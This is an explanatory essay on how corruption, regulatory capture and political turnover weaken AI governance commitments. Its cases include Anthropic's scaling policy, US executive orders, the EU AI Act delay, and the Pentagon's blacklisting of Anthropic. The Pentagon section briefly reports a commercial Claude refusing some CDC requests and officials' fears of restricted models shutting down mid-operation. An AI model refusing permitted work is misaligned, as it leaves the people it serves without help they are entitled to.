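# Political corruption, regulatory capture and changes of government as threats to AI governance commitments

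## How corruption, regulatory capture and changes of government undo AI commitments

An AI governance commitment is a public promise by a state or a company to take or avoid some action on artificial intelligence over several years. For example, a developer might promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and a government might promise to keep models that fail off the market. These promises differ greatly in legal strength, and company pledges are the weakest form. One such pledge is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 by Anthropic, the American maker of Claude. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and one from 2023 required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the US government. The European Union's AI Act is a statute, which only the EU's legislators can amend. The Council of Europe's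 framework convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is a treaty between states.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines "commitment" more strictly. An actor makes a commitment only if going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor much worse off, and the commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Many AI promises would probably not meet this definition. The looser sense is more practical for anyone judging a promise, because they usually don't yet know how much the actor would lose by breaking it.

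A commitment's durability is how long it stays in force and the promisor keeps it. A promise can stay in force for years while the promisor does little to carry it out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight pledges they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83.3%. On the pledge to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may be doing real security work it hasn't disclosed, but outsiders who have to rely on the pledge cannot tell whether it is.

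### Why a sensible promise becomes costly to keep

Commitments can fail without any wrongdoing. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the problem of time inconsistency, in which the policy that is best to announce in advance may no longer be best when the time comes to act.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. People would stay away if they believed this, but they expect that protecting houses will look worthwhile once they are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. The same problem can arise whenever people's decisions today depend on what they expect a government to do later. A government planning ahead takes into account how its policy will affect those decisions. Once people have made them, it no longer has that effect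 to consider, and a different policy becomes the best choice. The Nobel committee's summary, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that this requires neither a conflict between the government and its citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

Suppose a government announces that it will block any AI model that fails a safety test, hoping that developers will spend more on safety while designing their systems. A model then fails. The threat can no longer change how that model was designed, so the government weighs the danger of this one model against the jobs, tax revenue and military uses it would lose by blocking it. It may well grant an exemption. A developer who expects this has less reason to spend the money on safety.

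Anthropic's policy is a real but less clear-cut case. The company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the higher requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

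Part of this fits the theory of time inconsistency. Anthropic had hoped its pledge would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Anthropic then had that benefit but had not yet faced the burden of an actual pause. However, the company's explanation relies more on circumstances that turned out worse than it had hoped. The difference matters when designing a commitment, because binding the party making it in advance is the natural remedy for time inconsistency but may hold that party to a mistake if the facts have changed.

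Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the older policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change weakened only what it had promised for more capable models.

### Corruption, capture and turnover

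Time inconsistency creates a constant temptation to break promises. Corruption, regulatory capture and political turnover are three ways people act on that temptation, or break promises that were still worth keeping. Asking whether the act is lawful and whether the result is against the public interest helps to tell the three apart.

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted public power for private gain, including bribery and undisclosed self-dealing. This definition narrows the one in Transparency International's *What is corruption?* to public office. Corruption is usually a crime, but Transparency International also counts practices that the law sometimes allows, such as cronyism and patronage. Corruption usually harms the public, but the definition does not require harm. An official who takes a bribe to approve a safe model is corrupt even if the approval was correct.

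Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that no company sought. Most of the methods are legal, including lobbying, hiring former officials and steering which risks policymakers talk about. The idea goes back to Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also require evidence that the industry intended the shift in policy and acted to bring it about.

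Political turnover is the replacement of a leader or governing party, especially by one that depends on different supporters. A successor who answers to the same groups has less to gain from undoing what those groups wanted. Turnover through an election is lawful, and the resulting policy may or may not serve the public. It threatens AI commitments largely because of timing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that cooperation on AI safety needs sustained effort over years or decades, while politics operates on much shorter timescales. The damage can also begin before the election. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration alters expectations immediately, and an expected change probably has some of the same effect. For example, a company that foresees repeal in two years has little reason to hire a compliance team now.

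### The four forms of reversal

A reversal is the undoing of a commitment, and it can happen in four ways.

A rule is repealed when a body with the power to cancel it does so openly. The 2023 US executive order on AI ended this way after the presidency changed hands. A national law can have a similar effect by overriding state or local law, which is called pre-emption. Wei and colleagues list a poor federal policy that pre-empts state policies among the possible outcomes of regulatory capture.

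Diluting or delaying a rule leaves it in law but reduces or postpones what it requires. In June 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for stand-alone "high-risk" systems moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties stayed the same, and the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

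Non-enforcement and defunding undo a commitment without changing the text of the law. The regulator stops inspecting, quietly grants exceptions, or no longer has the staff to do its job. Someone who reads only the law would think the commitment was still being upheld.

Withdrawal means that a party leaves a commitment, as when a state leaves a treaty that still binds the others or a company retracts its own pledge. Anthropic's retraction of its pledge to pause is an example, although the rest of its policy stayed in place and has kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

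The table shows how each threat tends to produce each form. The entries are inferences from how the threats work, not measured frequencies.

| Form of reversal | Corruption | Regulatory capture | Political turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Uncommon where many people must vote, but one bought vote can decide a close one | Industry campaigns for repeal, or for a weak national law that pre-empts stricter state ones | The most typical route: a new leader or majority cancels a predecessor's rule |
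| Dilution or delay | An official sells an exemption or a favourable clause | The most typical route: industry shapes the definitions, standards and timetable | A new government reopens the rule to suit its supporters |
| Non-enforcement or defunding | The most typical route: an official takes payment to overlook breaches | The regulator comes to share the industry's view of what counts as a breach | New agency heads drop cases, or a new majority cuts the budget |
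| Withdrawal | A leader with a hidden stake takes the country out | Industry persuades the government that staying in harms competitiveness | A new government leaves an agreement its predecessor joined |

Visibility explains much of the pattern. Corrupt officials need secrecy, so they prefer skipped inspections to a repeal that makes the news. Regulatory capture tends to affect technical details that few outsiders read. A newly elected government often wants its supporters to see it remove the old rule, so changes of government are the easiest of the three threats to observe and probably the easiest to overrate.

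The threats can also work together, as in the much-cited case of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. The Third Bit blog post *Regulatory Capture* recounts a federal investigation's findings that the agency had accepted gifts and some illegal payments from companies it regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. Private gain and lax enforcement occurred together while the safety rules remained formally in force. It is harder to establish that the industry had captured the agency. Carpenter and Moss mention energy regulators who missed the risk of a spill while socialising with industry managers, and call capture in such cases plausible but far from proven.

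Changes of government can also combine with commercial pressure to weaken companies' promises. The anti-regulatory climate in national politics that Anthropic cited helped to undo the company's own pledge. Voluntary pledges are especially vulnerable because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues, rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, and no outside body takes over when its internal governance fails. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

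### When a commitment ought to end

Not every reversal of an AI commitment is a problem, because durability is valuable only when the commitment is worth keeping. Voters elect governments partly to change policy, and elections would be rather pointless if a government could never drop its predecessor's promises. Some rules are also bad from the start, and a rule that an industry wrote for its own benefit should not last.

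Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes this argument against AI law in particular. Legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and large technology companies are well placed to shape the resulting rules. Those rules can then lock in early designs and protect incumbents from competition. Dickinson would rather rely mostly on general law on fraud, negligence and contract. This is a strong argument against making detailed, technology-specific rules hard to change. It is weaker against a duty to report test results, which locks in little. It is also not an argument against durability itself, since stability is one of the things Dickinson values most in the general law.

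A captured rule may still be worth repairing rather than repealing. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit but the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Only strong capture justifies ending the commitment. Carpenter and Moss also complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it, frequently as a reason to scrap the regulation, so an accusation of capture can itself help reverse a commitment.

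A policy change is legitimate when a body with the proper authority makes it openly, through its normal procedure, and can be held to account for it. A reversal is a failure if someone bought it, or if industry influence turned it against the public interest. It is also a failure when officials let a rule lapse in practice while still claiming to apply it. A change can be made openly and still be a failure, because a captured body can approve it in a regular vote.

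The EU's delay to its AI Act shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate change from dilution or capture. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and gives the prevention of legal uncertainty as the reason for postponement. The same package banned "nudifying" tools, so it was not purely a retreat. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, approved it later that month. The procedure looks legitimate, but opinions differ on the substance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and criticises the amendments as largely cosmetic, a way of buying time. Someone who thinks the original duties were needed on the original date would call the same vote dilution.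 Showing capture would require evidence about industry's part in the decision, which a vote count cannot provide.

Settling such disagreements requires some standard of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the goals in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if they were challenged, the courts have upheld. This standard works reasonably well for non-enforcement, where the regulator is ignoring a goal that is still in law. It helps much less with repeal, because the legislature removes the statutory goal along with the rule.

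An assessment of a commitment can start with its legal form, which determines who can undo it and how many others would have to agree. The next step is to check for corruption, because any evidence tends to be concrete, such as a payment or an undisclosed shareholding. Regulatory capture comes third because it takes longer to establish, requiring a judgement about the public interest as well as proof of influence. The fourth step is mostly to estimate how likely a change of government is and what a new government would want to change. Choosing safeguards comes last because the right ones depend on which threat is most pressing.

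## What it takes to undo a national AI rule

A rough way to judge how firmly a rule is fixed is to count the people or bodies that must agree before it can change, which political scientists call veto players. A company can drop a pledge it made alone without anyone else's agreement, while amending the EU's AI Act takes three institutions. The effect of inaction also matters, since a statute stays in force if nobody acts but an unfinished bill lapses.

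The times in the table are estimates based on each procedure and on recent cases. They assume a determined opponent who has the votes, so they are closer to minimums than to forecasts.

| Form | Who can undo it | Steps | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | Publish a new policy | A day |
| US executive order | The president | Sign a new order, then have agencies revisit what they did under the old one | A day for the order, months or longer for the agencies' work |
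| US agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Propose repeal, take public comments, publish a final decision with reasons, defend it in court | One to two years, or a few months if Congress cancels a recent rule by special vote |
| US federal statute | Congress and the president | Win the House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature | Years, or months if the change can ride on a bill that has to pass |
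| EU regulation | Commission, Parliament and Council | The Commission proposes, and the other two agree a text | One to three years, or about seven months in a hurry |
| US state law | The state, Congress or a court | The state amends it, Congress overrides it, or a judge strikes it down | One legislative session for the state, months to years for a court |
| Bill not yet passed | Anyone who can stall it | None: the bill dies when the parliament ends | Whenever the parliament ends |

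Agency rules are hard for a new president to remove because regulators need good reasons to scrap a rule, just as they do to adopt one. The US Supreme Court held this in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering a rule for airbags alone, and the Court sent the decision back.

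### What outlasted Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most ambitious US attempt to oversee advanced AI up to then. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, he signed another order telling agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) lists Executive Order 14110 among several Biden-era AI measures that the new administration repealed almost immediately.

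The federal reporting requirement for developers ended at once. It had obliged companies training the largest models to disclose those training runs and the results of their safety tests. Biden had based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents wide powers over industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports, but it had not finished the rule by January. A finished rule would have remained law until the department completed the full repeal procedure. The new administration might have declined to enforce it, but a later one could have resumed enforcement.

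Much of the policy on the government's own use of AI continued in altered form. The White House budget office replaced its instructions to agencies in April 2025, but the new version still required chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Congress had already required some of this by law before Biden's order, which probably helps explain why it lasted.

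The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, also outlived the order, which had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up inside its standards agency, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fuelle and Lang see the renaming as a shift from broad worries about existential risk towards national security, like Britain's when it renamed its own institute that February. The American centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers and continued to study cyber and biological risks.

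Renaming a body is therefore weak evidence of reversal. Its budget, its staff and whether developers still give it models before release are better evidence. A president can change all of these fairly easily if no statute protects the body. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

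### The attempts to override state laws

The US has no general federal AI statute, so much of its binding AI regulation is in state law. Under the US Constitution, Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so if Congress has given it the power. A president cannot pre-empt them by executive order alone.

The first attempt was in Congress, where the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was an unusually easy route because budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Their main argument was that dozens of differing state laws would be confusing and costly to comply with. Fuelle and Lang describe this as an industry concern, though it is also a reasonable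 one for a small developer selling in every state.

The administration then tried to get a similar result, at first without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a draft statement suggesting that existing federal law pre-empts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

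Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC made the same objection to the FTC's statement. Butler is right that an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but a state may still change its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep federal money.

Federal pressure may have helped undo Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was among the broadest in the country. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both backed challenges to it in court, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it drops important safety and testing requirements. It is unclear how much the federal pressure contributed, because Polis had expressed doubts about the Act when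 he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it once, in August 2025, before the federal task force existed. State politics can also weaken such laws without federal pressure. Fuelle and Lang note that Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill in March 2025 and that Texas legislators cut theirs down heavily before passing it.

Companies can also challenge state laws on grounds other than pre-emption. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes xAI's free-speech suit against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. A judge refused to block the ban in September 2026, largely because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. xAI has appealed. The ruling gives other states little reassurance because it leaves the free-speech question open.

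Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would make the federal law a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in place. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

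By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, and state AI laws remained in force unless the states had changed them. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. A federal statute to override strict state laws would then need Democratic votes, and one to protect them would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Deadlock seems quite likely, and it would leave the state laws in force.

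### How the EU delayed its own statute

The AI Act took about three years to pass. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and the amendments were ready to become law seven months later. They needed approval from Parliament and from a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Requiring the Commission, Parliament and the Council to agree evidently does little to protect a law when all three want to change it.

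The timetable helped speed up the process. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Without a delay, companies would have faced the duties before the standards were ready, so even some supporters of the Act had a reason to agree to one. A statute that depends on unfinished standards is easier to postpone than the legislative procedure suggests.

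The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into products such as machinery and toys to August 2028. But the bans on the most harmful uses have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Commission adopted industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. The new dates also leave time for another round of amendments, so the December 2027 deadline could change again.

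### Why Canada's bill died and South Korea's law lasted

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Critics complained that it left the definition of that term to later regulations, and the minister responsible proposed extensive amendments in late 2023. The bill then stalled in committee. The governing Liberals had no majority, and an unrelated dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House of Commons from autumn 2024.

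On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill along with other unfinished government bills. The House can vote to revive such bills in the next session, but the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election before Parliament returned. The Liberals kept power, and Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in 2025 that the government would not bring the Act back wholesale. The bill did not return because the government lost interest in it, not because a different party took office.

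South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on schedule on 22 January 2026, despite a change of government. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. The Assembly passed the Act almost unanimously on 26 December. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June.

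The most obvious difference from Canada is that South Korea had passed its Act before its president changed. Lee would have needed a new vote in the Assembly to repeal it, whereas Carney could abandon the Canadian bill by doing nothing. But Lee also had little reason to seek repeal, since both main parties had supported the Act and he led one of them, the Democratic Party, when it voted in favor.

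The content of the law probably mattered too. The Korean Act combines support for the AI industry with fairly light duties and small fines, so companies had less to object to. Two cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that the date of final passage deserves more attention than the date of the next election, and that a bill's supporters should be wary of tying it to a larger, more contested one.

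### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Governments can also pressure a company to drop a pledge. The best-documented AI case is the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed chronology.

US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might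 use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never applied such a designation to an American company.

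The government mainly argues that armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. In a memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and accused the company of seeking an approval role in military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and filed a brief supporting the government.

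Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The company had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It believed the government was punishing it for its opinions on AI safety.

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair hearing beforehand and misused the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. No one disputed the evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. A senior official's email to the company about a contract also counted against the Pentagon. The official had written "we are very close here"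 on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute was not written for suppliers that openly enforce their own limits.

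The majority's worry has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But that was not the version made for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The risk of a refusal is a good reason to test a model or buy a different one, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. Partisanship does not fully explain the split between the courts. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

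On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the statute the appeals court considered, but Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider order to contractors.

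Anthropic has kept both limits, although it dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month as the ultimatum. Reuters reports the company's claim that it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation. The limits also bind only Anthropic. Hegseth told the company in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, so the limits may have lasted without preventing the uses they were meant to prevent. Other companies will have noticed that the government went from ultimatum to blacklisting in three days. Anthropic needed more than five months of litigation to win its first final judgment.

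### When the legal form misleads

Officials can often stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, so counting the steps to repeal can make the rule look safer than it is. US courts rarely intervene. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Birhane and colleagues cite a count of hundreds of cases in which the current US administration has halted, dropped or withdrawn enforcement over alleged corporate wrongdoing. The count covers corporate cases in general, so it is only weak evidence about AI rules.

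A rule on AI chip exports ended similarly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips companies could sell to most countries, with compliance due from 15 May. Two days before that date, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, without waiting for formal repeal. The table's estimate of one to two years to undo an agency rule would have been badly wrong as a forecast of how soon this one would stop restricting chip sales in practice.

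South Korea's Act needs the same check. The law survived to take effect on schedule, but that did not yet show that anyone was enforcing it, because the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Dated evidence of enforcement, such as the latest inspection, the latest penalty and the number of staff assigned to the work, is more useful here than the text of the law.

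An executive order can have effects that last after a president revokes it. Agencies may have hired people, signed agreements or issued guidance that stays in use, as they did under Biden's order. Orders that weaken AI rules can have lasting effects too. If a future president revoked Executive Order 14365, its task force and funding conditions would end, but any state that had repealed an AI law under pressure would have to pass it again to restore it.

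## Recognising corruption in decisions about AI

Corruption requires an official who controls a decision and someone who would gain a lot from it. In AI policy, the most tempting decisions usually concern one company or one shipment. Permission to export 100,000 advanced chips, at roughly $30,000 each, allows about $3 billion in sales, and a handful of officials can give it without a public vote. Bribing legislators to pass a law is much harder, because a majority has to vote for it.

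The exchanges in the table are hypothetical.

| Decision | What a corrupt exchange might look like | What trace it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | A foreign buyer invests in a business that an official's family owns, and the official pushes the licence through | Ownership records, approval against staff advice, unusual speed |
| Procurement | A supplier pays for work on an official's house, and the official writes the tender to suit its product | Requirements that only one bidder can meet, spending beyond the official's salary |
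| Data-centre permits | A developer promises a councillor consulting work, or overpays a relative for land | Land records, rezoning soon after a sale, consulting income on a disclosure form |
| Enforcement choices | A company under investigation pays an official's associate, and the official drops the case | A closed file with no written reasons, gentler treatment than similar companies received |
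| Appointment of auditors | An official approves an audit firm that a relative partly owns | Company records, a weak applicant chosen over stronger ones |

Most of these signs can also have innocent explanations. Diplomats may want a licence approved quickly, and sometimes only one company makes a suitable product. Oddities in a decision are much stronger evidence when they coincide with a payment. Enforcement is probably the hardest of the five to check, because the main trace is a missing document. If a company picks its own auditor, no official has sold a decision, so choosing a friendly auditor may be a conflict of interest but isn't corruption as defined here.

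Bribes often reach officials indirectly. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes an indictment of Honduras's former consul general in Atlanta, who allegedly sold consular appointments. Prosecutors say that two of her relatives deposited the cash in their own bank accounts, in amounts of $100 to $6,000. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) covers a former NATO procurement official who allegedly received help building and furnishing a house, and a finance director who admitted authorising payments to vendors, who used fake invoices to fund bribes. None of these cases involved AI, but a corrupt data-centre permit would probably leave much the same bank records as any other corrupt building permit.

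### What counts as a bribe in US law

To convict a federal official of bribery, US prosecutors must prove that the official corruptly sought or accepted something of value in return for being influenced in an "official act". The US Supreme Court made this harder to prove in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Virginia governor Robert McDonnell and his wife had accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his nutritional supplement. The governor arranged meetings for him, hosted an event and contacted other officials. The Court unanimously threw out the governor's convictions because the jury instructions had defined an official act too broadly.

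Under the Supreme Court's test for an "official act", the official must make a decision or take action on a specific matter, one concrete enough for an office to list, track and eventually close. Agreeing to do so is enough, as is pressing another official to act. Setting up a meeting or calling a colleague is not enough by itself.

A chip licence, a contract award or a building permit easily meets this test. But suppose a chip maker pays a White House aide $100,000 to get its chief executive a meeting with the export bureau. The aide may not have committed bribery, although the payment could break other rules and the meeting could be evidence of a larger bargain. If the aide instead took the money to press the bureau for a licence, that pressure would be an official act. The Court reasonably worried that a broader rule would let prosecutors threaten ordinary politics, because officials arrange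 meetings for constituents all the time. But under the narrower rule, paid access can escape the bribery statute, and such access is valuable in a field where few officials understand the technology.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned a reward paid after an official decision. The city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks for about $1.1 million, and the following year the seller gave the mayor, James Snyder, a $13,000 cheque, which Snyder said was for consulting. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the federal bribery statute for state and local officials does not cover gratuities, meaning rewards given for past acts without prior agreement. These officials face up to ten years in prison for a bribe but no penalty under this statute for a gratuity, whereas federal officials face up to 15 years for a bribe and up to two for an illegal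 gratuity.

This matters most for data centres, because local officials usually decide on zoning and permits. If a councillor votes for a data centre in March and the developer sends $50,000 as thanks in June, the statute applies only if they had agreed on the payment before the vote. Messages from before the vote are therefore more useful to a prosecutor than the bank transfer. State or city rules may still forbid a payment that wasn't agreed in advance, but they vary widely.

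### Conflicts of interest and David Sacks

An official who owns shares in AI companies can profit from a decision without anyone paying a bribe. A separate federal statute makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. But broad policy affecting many different groups is not a particular matter, so an official with AI shares can often work on general economic or technology policy. The official's superiors can also waive the rule if they find the interest too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The president and vice president are exempt.

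David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and crypto as a special government employee, a temporary status with a 130-day limit that let him remain a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. By June 2026 Fortune was calling him the "former AI czar". The article *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* summarises the New York Times's analysis of his financial disclosures, which found 708 technology investments, 449 of them in AI companies that his policies could help. Michigan Public (2025) reports that he sold holdings including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments with ties to AI.

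The White House gave Sacks two waivers. Jacobin's *Trump’s Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto* (2025) quotes one as covering "particular matters of general applicability", which in ethics law means matters affecting a whole industry rather than a named company. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the White House had acknowledged Sacks could affect the value of his own investments.

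Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" designed to let Sacks profit from his position. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, called the conflict-of-interest narrative false in the Times's report, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). She said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which AI investments he needed to sell, and that the job had cost him money. Jacobin notes that Trump had fired that office's director a month before the crypto waiver. The firing makes the office's involvement somewhat less reassuring, but it does not show that its advice was wrong.

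In September 2025, Warren and other Democrats also asked whether Sacks had exceeded his time limit. *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) says only that he "may have" done so.

The records show that Sacks had a large conflict of interest and official permission for it, but they do not show that he chose any policy to enrich himself. The figure of 449 is the number of companies, not the value of the holdings, and a venture fund often has small stakes in many firms. Holdings that broad also make motive hard to test, because almost any policy the industry likes would help some of them. For example, Executive Order 14365 assigned Sacks to help draft the proposal for overriding state AI laws. Both a sincere opponent of state regulation and an investor protecting a portfolio would have welcomed that task. The White House disclosed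 the conflict and waived it, so without evidence of motive the case falls outside the definition of corruption used here.

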